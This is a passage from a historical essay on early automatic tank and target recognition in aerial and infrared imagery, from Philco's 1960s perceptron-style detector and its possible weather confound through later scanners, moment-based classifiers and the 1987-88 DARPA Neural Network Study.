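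Training in the Mark I changed only the last layer of weights, whereas Philco designed both levels of its detector. In his 1991 foreword, Kanal wrote that the difficulty at the time was training a perceptron with several layers. The experimenter knows the correct final answer but not the correct output of each intermediate unit. Kanal called a paper on the subject by Block, Knight and Rosenblatt "murky indeed" and said it demonstrated no procedure that was sure to converge. Philco avoided the problem by giving every block the label of the whole photograph.

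(Kanal's foreword is confusing about the number of levels. He wrote that the first layer fed "two additional levels" of decision units, and also that the group called its networks two-layer because they did not count the input. The papers of 1964 and 1968 both describe two levels.)

### What is known of the samples and results

The army supplied photographs for imagery screening studies in the early and mid-1960s, and Harley, Kanal and Randall based their typical frame of 1,000 by 1,000 feet on them. The tank samples of 1964 may well have come from these photographs. Branwen, who examined the 1964 paper, thought the aircraft had flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting was similar throughout and possibly controlled. He also wrote that the number of images matched the tank story, but did not give the number. Versions of the story that give figures usually have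 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, with half of each kept for testing.

None of the three sources (the 1968 paper, Kanal's foreword and Branwen's essay) gives an error rate for tanks, on either design or test samples. They also do not explain how the experimenters chose the non-tank images. This matters because a tank is much easier to distinguish from open grass than from trucks, sheds and bushes of about the same size.

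The engineers knew that testing a classifier on the samples used to design it makes its error rate look considerably lower than it is. In 1968 they illustrated this by plotting the scores that one of their block classifiers gave to design samples and to test samples. They insisted that test samples be independent of the design process, as Highleyman had recommended in 1962.

Even a perfect result on a hundred non-tank images would have been little evidence that the machine could screen photographs. A machine with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent could pass such a test. If it then searched a million positions in each frame for one kind of target in one orientation, it would produce some 30,000 false alarms per frame.

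Such gaps were common in applied work. Ashok Agrawala, who reprinted the 1968 paper in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), complained in his preface that fully documented case histories existed only for the reading of printed characters.

### Classified reports and redirected money

According to Kanal, the method worked well enough in practice that the army agency funding the project classified the final reports, although the work had been unclassified until then. He was still annoyed in 1991, when he wrote, "We were unable to publish the classified results!"

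The decision to classify the report is weak evidence that the detector worked. An agency might classify a report because the machine was good, but also because the report contained reconnaissance photographs or described which targets the army cared about. Kanal gave no figures, but he didn't mention any failure or a later test on which the detector did badly. Branwen found no failure in the 1964 paper either.

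Kanal and Randall were still able to present the method twice around August 1964. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery's national conference, and on August 26 they gave a talk called "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" at WESCON, an electronics convention.

The army then lost interest in the Philco group's equipment. Kanal wrote that funding promised to the group went instead to another group working on coherent optical filtering, which uses laser light to compare a whole photograph with a reference pattern at once. His wording suggests he thought the sponsor was overly impressed by the technique. By 1968 the Philco group was writing up its arguments with support from an Air Force medical research laboratory.

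### The argument of 1968

Harley, Kanal and Randall wanted researchers to start from the army's problem and ask which machine could solve it. They thought too many became attached to a technique and then looked for a use for it. Their paper reads as a reply to the optical group, though they also criticize learning machines in it.

Philco's researchers calculated that the machine would have to make six billion decisions per frame, one for each combination of a million points, 60 orientations and perhaps 100 kinds of target. They wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, so each decision could have a false-alarm probability of only about 1 in 600 billion. They noted that many papers on pattern recognition treated 80 or 90 percent accuracy as very good, but wrote that a result of 90, 95 or even 99.9 percent usually shows that a technique is not applicable to the problem.

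This standard is much stricter than screening needs. They justified it by saying that an interpreter who receives a frame will not look only at the spot the machine has marked, so every false alarm means studying a whole frame. But a machine that sent one in ten empty frames to the interpreters would still remove 90 percent of the empty ones. The requirement to detect 95 percent of targets that were neither hidden nor camouflaged was also ambitious. They thought human screeners probably detected a smaller share, which is consistent with the army's tests on student interpreters.

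The second part of the argument was about speed.

| Machine | Assumed time per point | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that does everything in sequence | 1 microsecond | 21 days |
| Optical system, one reference pattern at a time | 1 microsecond | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Philco's electronic system, all 100 targets at once, one orientation at a time | 0.1 microsecond | 6 seconds |

The optical system processes all 300 points of the target area together, and in principle the whole frame. It produces an image whose brightness shows how well each place matches the reference pattern, and another device must then detect the places bright enough to count as matches. The authors knew of no device that could do this accurately over the whole image at once. A scanner would have to go over the output point by point for each of 6,000 combinations of target and orientation, which would remove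 most of the advantage of processing the points together.

Part of Philco's lead in the table comes from assuming a scan ten times faster than the optical system's. The paper's reason was that Philco's design could use a flying-spot scanner instead of a slower camera tube. The six-second figure also seems to be a mistake, because that design reads every point twice in each orientation to save on storage, which takes 12 seconds by the paper's own figures. Neither point changes the ranking, since at equal scanning speeds the electronic system would still need only about two minutes.

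They also compared the processing speed with the rate at which an aircraft would take photographs. A plane flying at 1,000 feet a second and photographing overlapping frames would take a picture every 0.6 seconds. At six seconds a frame, processing the pictures from one hour of flight would take ten hours, which they considered about the slowest acceptable rate.

They argued against learning machines on the grounds that going through the same samples repeatedly gains nothing if all the samples are available from the start. Many learning procedures, repeated indefinitely, end up with weights equivalent to Fisher's, which a computer could calculate in one operation. They thought correcting weights step by step made sense only when samples arrive one at a time or conditions change.

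This argument is largely right for a single unit. It holds for procedures that reduce the average squared error, but the perceptron's rule is different because it stops at any set of weights that classifies all the samples correctly. The argument is weaker for a network of several layers. Philco's method designs each block separately, as if it had to recognize a tank on its own. Training the whole network together could let some blocks specialize in cases that others get wrong. Nobody had a reliable way to train a whole network like this in 1968, but in 1991 Kanal acknowledged that trainable multilayer networks had come to dominate research in the field.

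The paper ends by holding its authors' own system to the same standard of testing as any other. It states that claims are no substitute for proof, and that component manufacturers could settle every question about the system except whether it could recognize targets. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the detection requirement, an experimenter would need to show the machine 59 targets of one kind without a miss, or 93 with one miss. For false alarms, the machine would have to search 300 empty frames for all 100 targets without a false alarm, or 475 frames with one.

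At 21 days a frame, a sequential computer would take about 17 years to process the 300 frames. The paper concluded that only a prototype running at nearly full speed could show whether a detector worked as a screening machine. It proposed one that would process a frame a minute, or 300 frames in five hours, and recommended using simulations and slower equipment beforehand to rule out bad ideas. A detector that had done well on hundreds of samples in 1964 had passed that preliminary stage, but by the paper's reasoning it had not been shown to work for screening.

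### Could it have learned the weather?

In most versions of the tank story, the network has learned to tell the photographs apart by their brightness. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled raising that objection at a talk in the 1960s, possibly to Philco's engineers. If the classifier received only the output of the Laplacian, it could not have used overall brightness, because adding the same amount to every point of a photograph does not change the resulting black-and-white image.

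Stronger sunlight, though, multiplies the values instead of adding the same amount to each, because a surface reflects a certain proportion of the light that falls on it. If the light doubles, the point of 120 among neighbors of 100 becomes 240 among neighbors of 200, and the Laplacian gives 960 − 800 = 160 instead of 80. With a fixed threshold of 100, the point changes from white in the dimmer photograph to black in the brighter one.

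The density of film rises roughly with the logarithm of the light, so doubling the light adds a constant to the density, which the Laplacian would remove. But a scanner that measures the light coming through the film, without converting it to density, still gets a proportional change. Longer development also increases the contrast of the whole picture. Philco could have compensated by raising and lowering the threshold with the contrast, as Cornell's detection filter did, but the surviving accounts don't make clear whether it did.

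With a fixed threshold, a difference in contrast alone could have separated the two sets. For example, the Laplacian values of rough grass with no tank in it might be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 60 under cloud. If sunshine doubled the contrasts, the standard deviation would rise to 120. If the machine turned a point black when its value exceeded 100, about 5 percent of points would be black under cloud and 20 percent in sunshine. A block of 30 points would then have one or two black points on a cloudy day and about six on a sunny one.

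If all the tank samples came from the sunny day, a unit could count black points and output "tank" for four or more. It would be right about 88 percent of the time on sunny grass and 95 percent on cloudy grass, if the points varied independently. The second level would combine 27 such decisions and hardly ever be wrong. Neighboring points are actually related and the blocks overlap, so the detector would make more errors than this, but it could still easily learn to tell sunny from cloudy.

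Calculating the weights does not prevent this. In the first section's invented example of three patches, the difference between the tank and non-tank averages is 1 for brightness and −0.5 for the dark shape. Statistical design would therefore give brightness more weight, as the perceptron's corrections did.

The Laplacian keeps the edge of a tank's shadow along with the edge of the tank. This shadow is not strictly a confound, because the tank casts it, and photo interpreters use shadows too. But a detector that relied on it would fail under cloud. The shadows of trees and bushes would be a confound if only the non-tank samples came from an overcast day, because any sharp shadow in the window would then count as evidence of a tank.

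The ground could have had the same effect. Photographs of tanks on a training area would show churned earth and track marks, and the reduction to black and white would preserve these better than it preserved the smooth top of a vehicle. A classifier might learn to associate tanks with rough ground and then mistake plowed fields for tanks.

Branwen doubted that the system could have fitted overall brightness, and he was right if the difference in brightness is purely additive. He saw no clouds in the photographs, but they were taken from low altitude, so the sky above the aircraft could still have been overcast. The best evidence in Philco's favor is his impression that the lighting was similar in both sets. Similar lighting would rule out the weather as an explanation, but the experimenters didn't report it themselves. Elsewhere in the essay he says that they "correctly constructed" their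 training set to avoid the problem, which is more than these observations establish.

It is unclear from the 1968 paper and Kanal's foreword whether the tank and non-tank samples came from the same frames, and Branwen doesn't address the question. If they did, the light, the film and its development were the same for both, so the classifier could not have used them to tell the samples apart. It might still have used track marks, since they lie close to the tanks.

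A mistake of this kind would have been hard to miss in a machine designed for screening. Each frame contains a million positions for the window, almost all of them without a tank, so a machine that detected sunshine instead of tanks would report tanks all over a single sunny frame. Tests on separate small samples would not show this pattern. If Philco's engineers went on to search whole frames, the results were presumably in the reports that the army classified.

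## Tank recognition outside Philco, 1963 to 1986

The army shifted funding from Philco to optical equipment that could compare a whole photograph with a reference shape at once, though that did not guarantee the equipment could recognize a vehicle. Other groups kept working on electronic classifiers, and two of them published error rates for tanks, which Philco's surviving papers lack.

### Searching a photograph with light and film

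To search a photograph for a shape, an engineer can make a mask with a hole of that shape and shine light through the photograph and the mask together. If *P* is the share of light that the photograph lets through at each point, and *M* is the same for the mask, the total light that gets through with the mask at position (*a*, *b*) is

*C*(*a*, *b*) = ∬ *M*(*x*, *y*) *P*(*x* + *a*, *y* + *b*) d*x* d*y*.

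The total is large where the clear parts of the photograph line up with the hole. An optical system can form an image of *C*, in which a bright spot marks each match.

Coherent optical filtering gets the same result with laser light. A lens spreads the light from the photograph across a plane, where each point receives light from stripes of one spacing and direction. Light from broad areas lands near the center, and light from fine detail lands farther out. A filter in this plane weights and delays the light according to the target's pattern of stripes. A second lens then turns the filtered light back into an image, with bright spots where the photograph matches the target.

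In *Automatic Photo Reading*, a 1963 article from a Ford Motor Company research laboratory, Hawkins and Munsey thought that a single comparison of this kind was too crude. In their example, a search for cars, no real car matches an ideal dark rectangle perfectly, so the engineer has to accept somewhat imperfect matches. But their photograph also contained a shadow as wide as a car, with nearly square corners, that differed from the rectangle only in being too long. If the shadow matches as well as the worst-matching car, no threshold can accept that car and reject the shadow.

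They were also dissatisfied with electronic "brains", among which they counted Murray's perceptron, because these could handle too few points. They wanted the resolution of film and the ability to make many decisions in sequence, so they proposed using film to make the decisions. High-contrast film turns nearly opaque where it receives more than a certain amount of light and stays nearly clear where it receives less. Exposing a sheet of it behind the photograph and mask therefore applies the same threshold logic unit at every point of the picture, comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. For negative weights, the engineer exposes the film a second time through the negative of the picture. The developed film then serves as the input to the next step.

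Hawkins and Munsey tried this on an aerial photograph of a residential area. They looked only for dark cars pointing in one of two perpendicular directions. One step marked edges as long as a car, and the next kept pairs of these edges a car's width apart. Two more steps did the same for short edges a car's length apart. The last step kept only places where both pairs were present.

The process found "a significant proportion" of the cars it was meant to find and rejected most of the houses, trees and backyards. Hawkins and Munsey gave no count. They believed that a fuller version, covering about eight ranges of direction, could detect more than 85 percent of the vehicles in the photograph, but they had worked out the sequence by studying those same vehicles. In a preliminary test on drawn shapes, their process for marking sharp corners missed some corners. They attributed the misses to dust,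 crude optics and uneven development. The process also marked a place where two triangles merged into something like a thin line.

In modern terms, their system is a convolutional network with weights chosen by hand. It overcame their objection to the single mask because it could check a car's length and width separately. But it lost much of the speed of optics because somebody had to expose and develop a film at each stage. It also could not learn from examples, so somebody would have had to study pictures and design masks again for every new target.

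### A scanner that ignores position and direction

CONFLEX I, the learning machine that had impressed NPIC's visitors in 1963, was meant to classify aerial photographs for a study that ended in 1966. The contractor's final report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (April 29, 1966), comes from the CIA's files. The CIA blacked out the company's name, but it was probably Scope Incorporated of Falls Church, Virginia. Malcolm Uffelman, the engineer who had presented CONFLEX I in 1962, and Holford patented the same kind of scanner and processor for Scope in *Time Domain Prenormalizer* (1971).

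CONFLEX I's disc memory failed, so the engineers had to simulate the machine on two general-purpose computers, carrying the data between the stages on punched paper tape. The sponsor told them to stop working on operational requirements and the design of a prototype, and to concentrate on testing the scanner.

Philco's detector had to look for each target in 60 orientations. The 1966 scanner was meant to avoid this with a form of prenormalization, taking measurements that stay the same when a target moves or turns. It swept a long, narrow slit across the picture and recorded the total light through the slit at each moment. It then repeated the sweep with the slit at many other angles.

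An invented example is a bright letter L, three points high and two points wide, on a dark ground. A vertical slit moving from left to right covers the three bright points of the upright and then the one at the end of the foot, so the signal is 3, 1. Moving the L up or down doesn't change this signal, and moving it to the right only delays it. A horizontal slit moving down the picture gives 1, 1, 2. If the L turns clockwise by a quarter turn, the vertical slit gives 2, 1, 1 and the horizontal slit gives 3, 1. The slits have exchanged signals, and one signal is now reversed. A horizontal slit moving up the original picture would also have given 2, 1, 1. If the slit sweeps in every direction around a full circle, turning the object changes only the order in which the signals arrive.

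The processor therefore had to measure the shape of the signals and ignore when they occurred. In the "time-domain" version, the electronics compared each short stretch of signal with ten reference waveforms and counted how often it matched each of them closely enough. According to Uffelman and Holford, the measure of a match was

*φ* = (⟨*VL*⟩ − ⟨*V*⟩⟨*L*⟩) / √[(⟨*V*²⟩ − ⟨*V*⟩²)(⟨*L*²⟩ − ⟨*L*⟩²)],

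where *V* is the signal, *L* is the reference waveform and the angle brackets stand for the average over the stretch. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient from statistics. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the two have nothing in common and −1 if one is the other upside down. The processor ignored the sign, so a dark object on light ground counted the same as a light object on dark ground.

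The formula removes both the average level and the scale of a signal, so 2, 4, 2 and 30, 50, 30 match any reference waveform equally well. The counts therefore stay the same if the whole photograph becomes brighter or gains contrast evenly, a useful property that the engineers did not emphasize, whereas Philco's Laplacian removed only the added brightness. A time-domain classifier would have had trouble telling two sets of photographs apart by exposure or development, though it could still have used shadows or snow.

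The computer turned each of the ten counts into 100 inputs of +1 or −1, so a count at half the maximum gave 50 of each. The computer then multiplied each of the 1,000 inputs by a weight and added the results. Training corrected the weights after each mistake, much as in a perceptron, and continued until the sum for every training sample was on the correct side of the threshold by a set margin.

A "frequency-domain" version used filters to measure how much of the signal lay in each frequency band. Closely spaced details in the photograph produce high frequencies as the slit passes over them, and broad shapes produce low ones. This processor could generate 5,000 values for each picture, but the tape punch was so slow that the engineers settled for 400.

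### Which tanks, and how many the machine recognized

The engineers obtained photographs from the Army and the Air Force. They mounted the pictures as slides, each showing one target or a group of identical targets with clear outlines, about a tenth the size of the frame. Because someone had already found the targets and cut them out of the film, the engineers avoided the segmentation problem that had stopped the Cornell group's recognizer from working on real photographs.

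Most of the subjects were not military. The list of targets includes dams, runways, cities, railroads, roads, buildings, bridges and aircraft, as well as "tanks" and "tactical vehicles (e.g., trucks, etc.)". The report does not define "tanks", and other researchers of the period who wrote about tanks in aerial photographs usually meant storage tanks. Here they were probably armored vehicles, because they are listed alongside trucks and the engineers used them to test whether recognition still worked after rotation. Round storage tanks would have been an odd choice for that test, although pipes, shadows or neighboring tanks could have made the rotation visible.

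The main test of the time-domain system on tanks used new photographs. The background class contained natural terrain and other man-made objects. The system correctly identified 88.9 percent of the tank samples and 61.4 percent of the background samples, for a reported overall accuracy of 84.3 percent.

The overall figure makes the system look better than it was. It is a weighted average of the other two, and the three figures are consistent only if about five in six test samples were tanks. A machine that always answered "tank" would have been right on about 83 percent of them. The system had clearly learned to reject some of the background, but it still mistook 38.6 percent of it for tanks. On the strip of film imagined in the first section, with 10 tanks in 10,000 patches, it would find about nine of the tanks and also report nearly 3,900 empty patches as tanks.

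An interpreter might still have found such a machine useful, since it would remove about 60 percent of the empty patches. But the targets filled their slides, whereas a roll of film is a series of continuous photographs. A window moving over one of these would often catch half a tank, or a tank with a road and a shed, and the slit would add together the light from all of them.

For the rotation test, the engineers presented about 50 new tank pictures at four orientations.

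| Orientation | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Quarter turn | 45 | 7 | 87% |
| Half turn | 45 | 7 | 87% |
| Three-quarter turn | 43 | 9 | 83% |

A chi-square test, which checks whether differences are larger than chance would produce, found no significant change, and the engineers accepted that recognition did not depend on orientation. But with about 50 pictures in each row, the test could easily have missed a real drop of five or ten percentage points, and the engineers acknowledged that such a test cannot give the probability of wrongly accepting a claim like this. The results are still good evidence that the slit scan made recognition largely independent of orientation, because a system that depended strongly on orientation would have failed badly on pictures turned by 90 degrees.

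The same processor had earlier sorted new pictures into three classes, correctly identifying 96.8 percent of aircraft, 67.9 percent of crossroads and 60 percent of bridges.

The frequency-domain system did worse. In tests of man-made targets, including tanks, against natural terrain, it detected 362 of 471 targets (77 percent) and raised false alarms on 150 of 408 background samples (37 percent). These totals combine tests on new pictures with tests on training pictures that the engineers had only shifted or rotated. The engineers said that most of their experiments used the training pictures because tests on new pictures were harder to set up.

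Its results also depended heavily on which classes the engineers compared. It classified 88 percent of runways correctly when the alternative was roads. When the alternative was orchards, it called nearly everything an orchard and classified only 16.7 percent of runways correctly.

### What the diagnostic tests found

To find out which of the time-domain measurements separated tanks from background, the engineers compared the distribution of each reference waveform's counts for the tank samples with the distribution for the background. A waveform is of little use if the two distributions are very similar. The average similarity was 0.76 for a set of ten waveforms made of sine functions, and 0.66 for another set made of Laguerre functions, which start abruptly and die away. The engineers concluded that the Laguerre set would classify tanks better, but most of their tests had used the sine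 functions.

This analysis examined a classifier more carefully than any surviving paper on the perceptron or Philco's detector. It showed that the second and third sine functions mattered most, but not which object in the photograph had produced the matching signal, because a tank's outline, its shadow and the edge of the track it stood on all passed under the same slit.

Tests on drawn shapes measured how much detail the scanner could register. After training on three samples of each shape, the frequency-domain system distinguished octagons from circles without an error, but it got only 54 percent of squares right when the alternative was rectangles. It was correct 52.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, at telling regular spoked figures from ones with a spoke out of place. The engineers blamed slight differences in width between the scanner's slits, which varied the signal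 about as much as the thinnest lines did.

The engineers also suspected that they had trained the classifier for too long. They continued until it made no errors on the training pictures, so the weights had to accommodate very poor examples of a class as well as good ones, which might have made the classifier worse on new pictures. Later researchers would call this overfitting. The engineers did not test this explanation by training for less time.

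### The shortage of photographs

By the end of the program, the engineers thought progress depended "almost solely on an ample supply of imagery". They wanted several hundred examples of each of several hundred kinds of target. For their own equipment, they asked for a well-controlled collection of 10,000 or 20,000 pictures.

They complained about honesty as well as quantity. Each company tested its recognizer on photographs that suited it, "since good results promote any program", and a sponsor had no way to compare the results. One company's device could classify a photograph as an airfield while another's classified the same photograph as a bridge. They proposed a common library of indexed film showing each kind of target under different conditions, including changes of season, surroundings, scale and film quality. They also wanted prints of the same photographs at several levels of contrast.

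Such a library would have been well suited to exposing a detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. A proposal for a target recognizer in the CIA's files, apparently from the same company, mainly describes how to cope with movement and rotation, but adds that the measurements must also hold up when illumination, season and contrast change. The company therefore knew about these other changes but had not yet tested for them, since the 1966 tests covered only movement and rotation.

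The engineers also suggested that machines and people classify the same pictures, and said the army's research on screening by interpreters could supply material. Human performance was a sensible standard, since the army's students missed many areas of activity.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was paying for trainable classifiers that were not meant to recognize targets. In *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, a paper presented in March 1969, engineers at Bendix Research Laboratories described work on mapmaking for the Rome Air Development Center. One of their machines had to choose places in a photograph that another device could match precisely in an overlapping photograph. They began with 89 measurements of each place and kept 24, discarding those that were poor indicators of its quality or duplicated others.

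Bendix divided its samples into a design set and a test set, and compared performance on the two to judge whether it had enough samples. If a classifier does much better on the design set, it needs more samples. An army study of tanks the following year had too few samples to make this comparison.

### Moments from photographs of one tank

In April 1970, James Rapp of the army's Ballistic Research Laboratories reported an attempt to distinguish pieces of a tank from pieces of its surroundings. He worked with Donald Roberts and Jerry Milton of the Rome Air Development Center. Their two-part paper is in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971).

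They described each piece of photograph by its moments, which summarize how brightness is spread over it. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness at a point, the computer first divides it by the total brightness of the piece to get *D*(*x*, *y*). The moment with exponents *i* and *j* is then

*M*ᵢⱼ = Σ (*x* − *x̄*)ⁱ (*y* − *ȳ*)ʲ *D*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all points and (*x̄*, *ȳ*) is the center of brightness. The moment with *i* = 2 and *j* = 0 is small if the brightness is concentrated near a vertical line through the center, and large if it lies toward the left and right edges. Fourth powers give still more weight to the edges. Rapp used 27 features, some of them plain moments and others combinations of moments. Six of the combinations stay the same when a pattern moves, turns or changes size, and other researchers had used these successfully on printed letters.

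Rapp said that dividing by the total made the moments insensitive to the brightness of the scene and the exposure time. This is true if the brightness of every point changes in proportion. With brightnesses of 1, 2 and 1 at positions −1, 0 and 1, the second moment is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and doubling all three leaves it at 0.5. But if haze or fogged film adds 1 to each point, the brightnesses become 2, 3 and 2, and the moment rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. Philco's Laplacian was unaffected by adding the same amount to every point, but it doubled if all the brightnesses doubled.

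Rapp also calculated the moments after two kinds of preprocessing. One was a Laplacian that covered a larger neighborhood than usual. The other, which he called the gradient, replaced each point with the sum of the squared differences from its neighbors. Taking differences removes any uniform added brightness, and dividing by the total then removes proportional changes in brightness, so these features were protected against both.

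The samples came from 11 photographs of one medium tank in front of a grove of trees. The tank turned 30 degrees in place between photographs. Its wheels were visible, so the camera must have viewed it from the side, not from overhead. From the digitized photographs, Rapp cut squares covering about one and a half meters of the tank and reduced each to 25 by 25 points. He had 70 squares of tank, of which 32 showed wheels, 22 the turret and 16 the front or back. The other 64 squares showed trees or foreground, all from a single photograph because the background was the same in all 11.

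He tested one feature at a time and chose the threshold that best separated tank squares from background squares. His score was the fraction of each class that was classified correctly, averaged over the two classes, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Feature | Version of picture | Classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second moment about a vertical axis | Gray | Tank and background | 0.58 |
| Second moment about a horizontal axis | Gray | Tank and background | 0.74 |
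| Fourth moment about a horizontal axis | Gradient | Tank and background | 0.84 |
| Fourth moment about a horizontal axis | Gray | Wheels and trees | 0.96 |

The best score for separating tank from background was 0.84. The elaborate features designed to ignore position, rotation and size did relatively badly. This is unsurprising, because they describe a whole object on a plain background, and a square cut out of the side of a tank has no outline. Preprocessing made some pairs of classes easier to separate and others harder.

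Roberts then combined all 27 features. He used an interactive computer system that plotted the samples on a screen, where an analyst could look for groups and select them with a light gun. He divided the tank and background samples into smaller classes and separated these in pairs with Fisher's discriminant, the method used to calculate Philco's weights. With the gray pictures, he made only one error in telling tank from background, and reported 99.2 percent correct. The gradient version gave 98.4 percent. These percentages fit 133 samples, not 134, so he seems to have left out an outlier he had found on the screen.

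Roberts got these results on the same samples he used to design the classifier. He was open about this and called the results preliminary, explaining that he had too few samples to set any aside. They prove little because the classes were so small. There were only 25 squares of trees and 16 of the front or back of the tank. With 27 features and an adjustable threshold, a weighted sum can separate 41 points under about 99 percent of all possible ways of dividing them into two groups, so one could almost certainly have separated these squares perfectly even if they had been labeled at random. The larger pairs of classes were harder to separate by chance, so the features probably carried some real information, as Rapp's single-feature scores also suggest.

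The weather is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the tank and the trees were in the same photographs. Differences in the film are harder to rule out. The tank squares came from 11 exposures and the background squares from only one. If that frame was slightly more fogged than the others, all the background samples shared a difference that most of the tank samples lacked, and the gray version of the features could reflect it. Rapp and Roberts could have checked for this by taking background squares from the other ten photographs and seeing whether the classifier labeled the same trees "tank" in a different exposure.

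Even without this problem, the study could only have shown that a computer can tell one tank from the grove behind it. Roberts acknowledged this limit, describing the task as narrow, with one tank in one environment. He hoped to test the classifier on more samples.

### From photographs to heat images

The army's Night Vision Laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, hosted the 1970 conference. The laboratory was interested in seeing targets in the dark. In the following years, much of the work on tank recognition moved from photographs to forward-looking infrared (FLIR), a sensor that forms images from heat. A FLIR image shows warm surfaces as brighter or darker than cool ones, by day or night. It reaches a computer as an electrical signal, so there is no film to develop.

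The change to thermal images made segmentation easier in favorable cases. A tank that has been driving is warmer than the ground, so a computer may be able to separate the two with a simple threshold. In the late 1970s, a group at the University of Maryland, where Rosenfeld led research on image processing, worked with the Night Vision Laboratory to develop methods for finding tanks and trucks in these images.

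The threshold is hard to choose because no single value suits every object. Suppose the ground has a brightness of about 20, a tank 50 and a patch of sunlit rock 35. A threshold of 25 picks out both the tank and the rock, and merges them into one region if they touch. A threshold of 45 isolates the tank but would miss a truck elsewhere in the image that is cooler than the rock, with a brightness of 30.

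One of the Maryland methods tried a series of thresholds. At each one, the computer joined neighboring points above the threshold into regions and compared the border of each region with the places where brightness changed sharply. The right threshold for an object puts the border of the region on the object's edge. If 36 of the 40 points on a border lie on sharp edges, the region is a good candidate, but if only 10 do, it is more likely to be a patch of ground that gets gradually warmer toward the middle. The computer kept the best candidates and measured their size, shape and contrast. A classifier then used these measurements to reject clutter and distinguish between types of vehicle.

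The Cornell engineers had proposed this sequence for photographs in the early 1960s, with detection, silhouettes, measurements and classification as separate steps. It reduces the risk that a classifier will learn the background, because the classifier receives measurements of one region instead of the whole picture. An experimenter can also check whether the selected region is a tank or something else, such as a bush.

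Thermal images also have confounds. A recently run engine appears as a bright spot, and tracks and wheels warm up with use. A tank left cold overnight has none of this heat, and after sunrise its metal and the surrounding soil warm at different rates. At some times of day the tank and the ground reach the same temperature and the contrast disappears. It then returns with the tank darker than the ground instead of brighter. If an army records all its target images during exercises, with engines running, a classifier can do very well even on held-out images by detecting hot engines, and then miss parked tanks at dawn.

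## The DARPA Neural Network Study, 1987 to 1988

In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, began to reconsider neural networks. Researchers had found a practical way to train networks with several layers, and about 2,000 people attended a conference on the subject in San Diego that June. DARPA commissioned a five-month study to find out how much of the excitement was justified. The final report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), includes a test on infrared images of tanks, although the network in that test did not learn.

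### Backpropagation

A single-layer network cannot recognize tanks in heat images by their contrast with the ground if a tank can be either warmer or cooler than the ground. Suppose a detector has two inputs. The first is 1 if the object is warm, the second is 1 if the ground around it is warm, and the detector should output 1 only when the two differ. To accept both kinds of contrast, a single threshold logic unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* needs *w*₁ ≥ *θ* and *w*₂ ≥ *θ*. To reject a cool object on cool ground, it needs *θ* > 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at least 2*θ*, which is greater than *θ*, so the unit wrongly accepts a warm object on warm ground. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had used this kind of problem, called "exclusive or", to show the limits of the perceptron.

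Two intermediate units solve this problem. One responds to a warm object on cool ground and the other to a cool object on warm ground, and a final unit accepts either. An engineer can easily choose these weights by hand, but training the network to find them is difficult because nobody knows the right outputs for the intermediate units. Kanal recalled this difficulty from his time at Philco. According to Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, it was the main reason neural network research fell out of favor in the 1960s. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) calls multilayer training a "reverse salient", the part of a technology that lags and holds back the rest.

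Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, uses the error at the output to calculate a correction for each intermediate unit. It replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, output = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the weighted sum, so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly. Suppose two intermediate units output 0.8 and 0.5, and their weights to the final unit are 1 and −1. The final sum is 0.3 and the output is 0.574, but the right answer is 1. The final unit's correction signal is its error times the slope of the curve, or 0.426 × 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.104. An intermediate unit's signal is this number times its weight to the final unit and the slope of its own curve. The first unit gets 0.104 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.017, and the second gets 0.104 × (−1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.026. Training then changes every weight in proportion to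 the signal of the unit it leads to and the input it carries. The weights on active inputs to the first unit rise a little, and those to the second fall, because the second unit was lowering the output, which needed to rise. Repeating this over many examples usually reduces the error, though it does not always find the best weights.

Backpropagation could train the blocks of a detector like Philco's to each perform part of the recognition task. It could also train them to recognize the weather together, since it uses any feature that reduces the error on the training samples.

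### Five months of presentations

Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office first asked researchers for position papers and received almost 300. Before they arrived, Alfred Gschwendtner of Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center that MIT runs, suggested a national study. Lincoln Laboratory organized it, and Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had worked on trainable threshold units since about 1960, directed it. The study ran from October 8, 1987, to February 26, 1988. The Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association published it as Widrow's *Darpa Neural Network Study* (1988), with a foreword by Lupo, and Lincoln Laboratory issued its own technical report in March 1989.

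Five panels covered the state of the field, theory, simulation tools, applications and new hardware, and a sixth drew up a program plan. The panels heard roughly 250 presentations, including one by Minsky called "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques could do the same things. His questions came up repeatedly during the study.

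Many of the people answering these questions had a stake in the answers. Jon Leonard of Hughes Aircraft chaired the applications panel, and one of its members came from Nestor, a company that sold neural networks. The panel chose 11 applications to feature, including systems from Hughes and Nestor and one that Widrow had helped develop. The developers wrote the descriptions themselves. This was probably hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the performance figures are the developers' own claims.

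### Measuring networks by their connections

The participants measured a network's size in interconnects, or weighted connections, and its speed in interconnects processed per second. Each interconnect requires a multiplication and an addition. A layer of 64 by 64 units has 4,096 units, so connecting every unit in one such layer to every unit in another takes 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million, interconnects.

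MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated the speed of the available simulation tools at roughly 10 million interconnects per second and that of a fly at a billion. An ordinary IBM PC/AT could process 25,000 per second.

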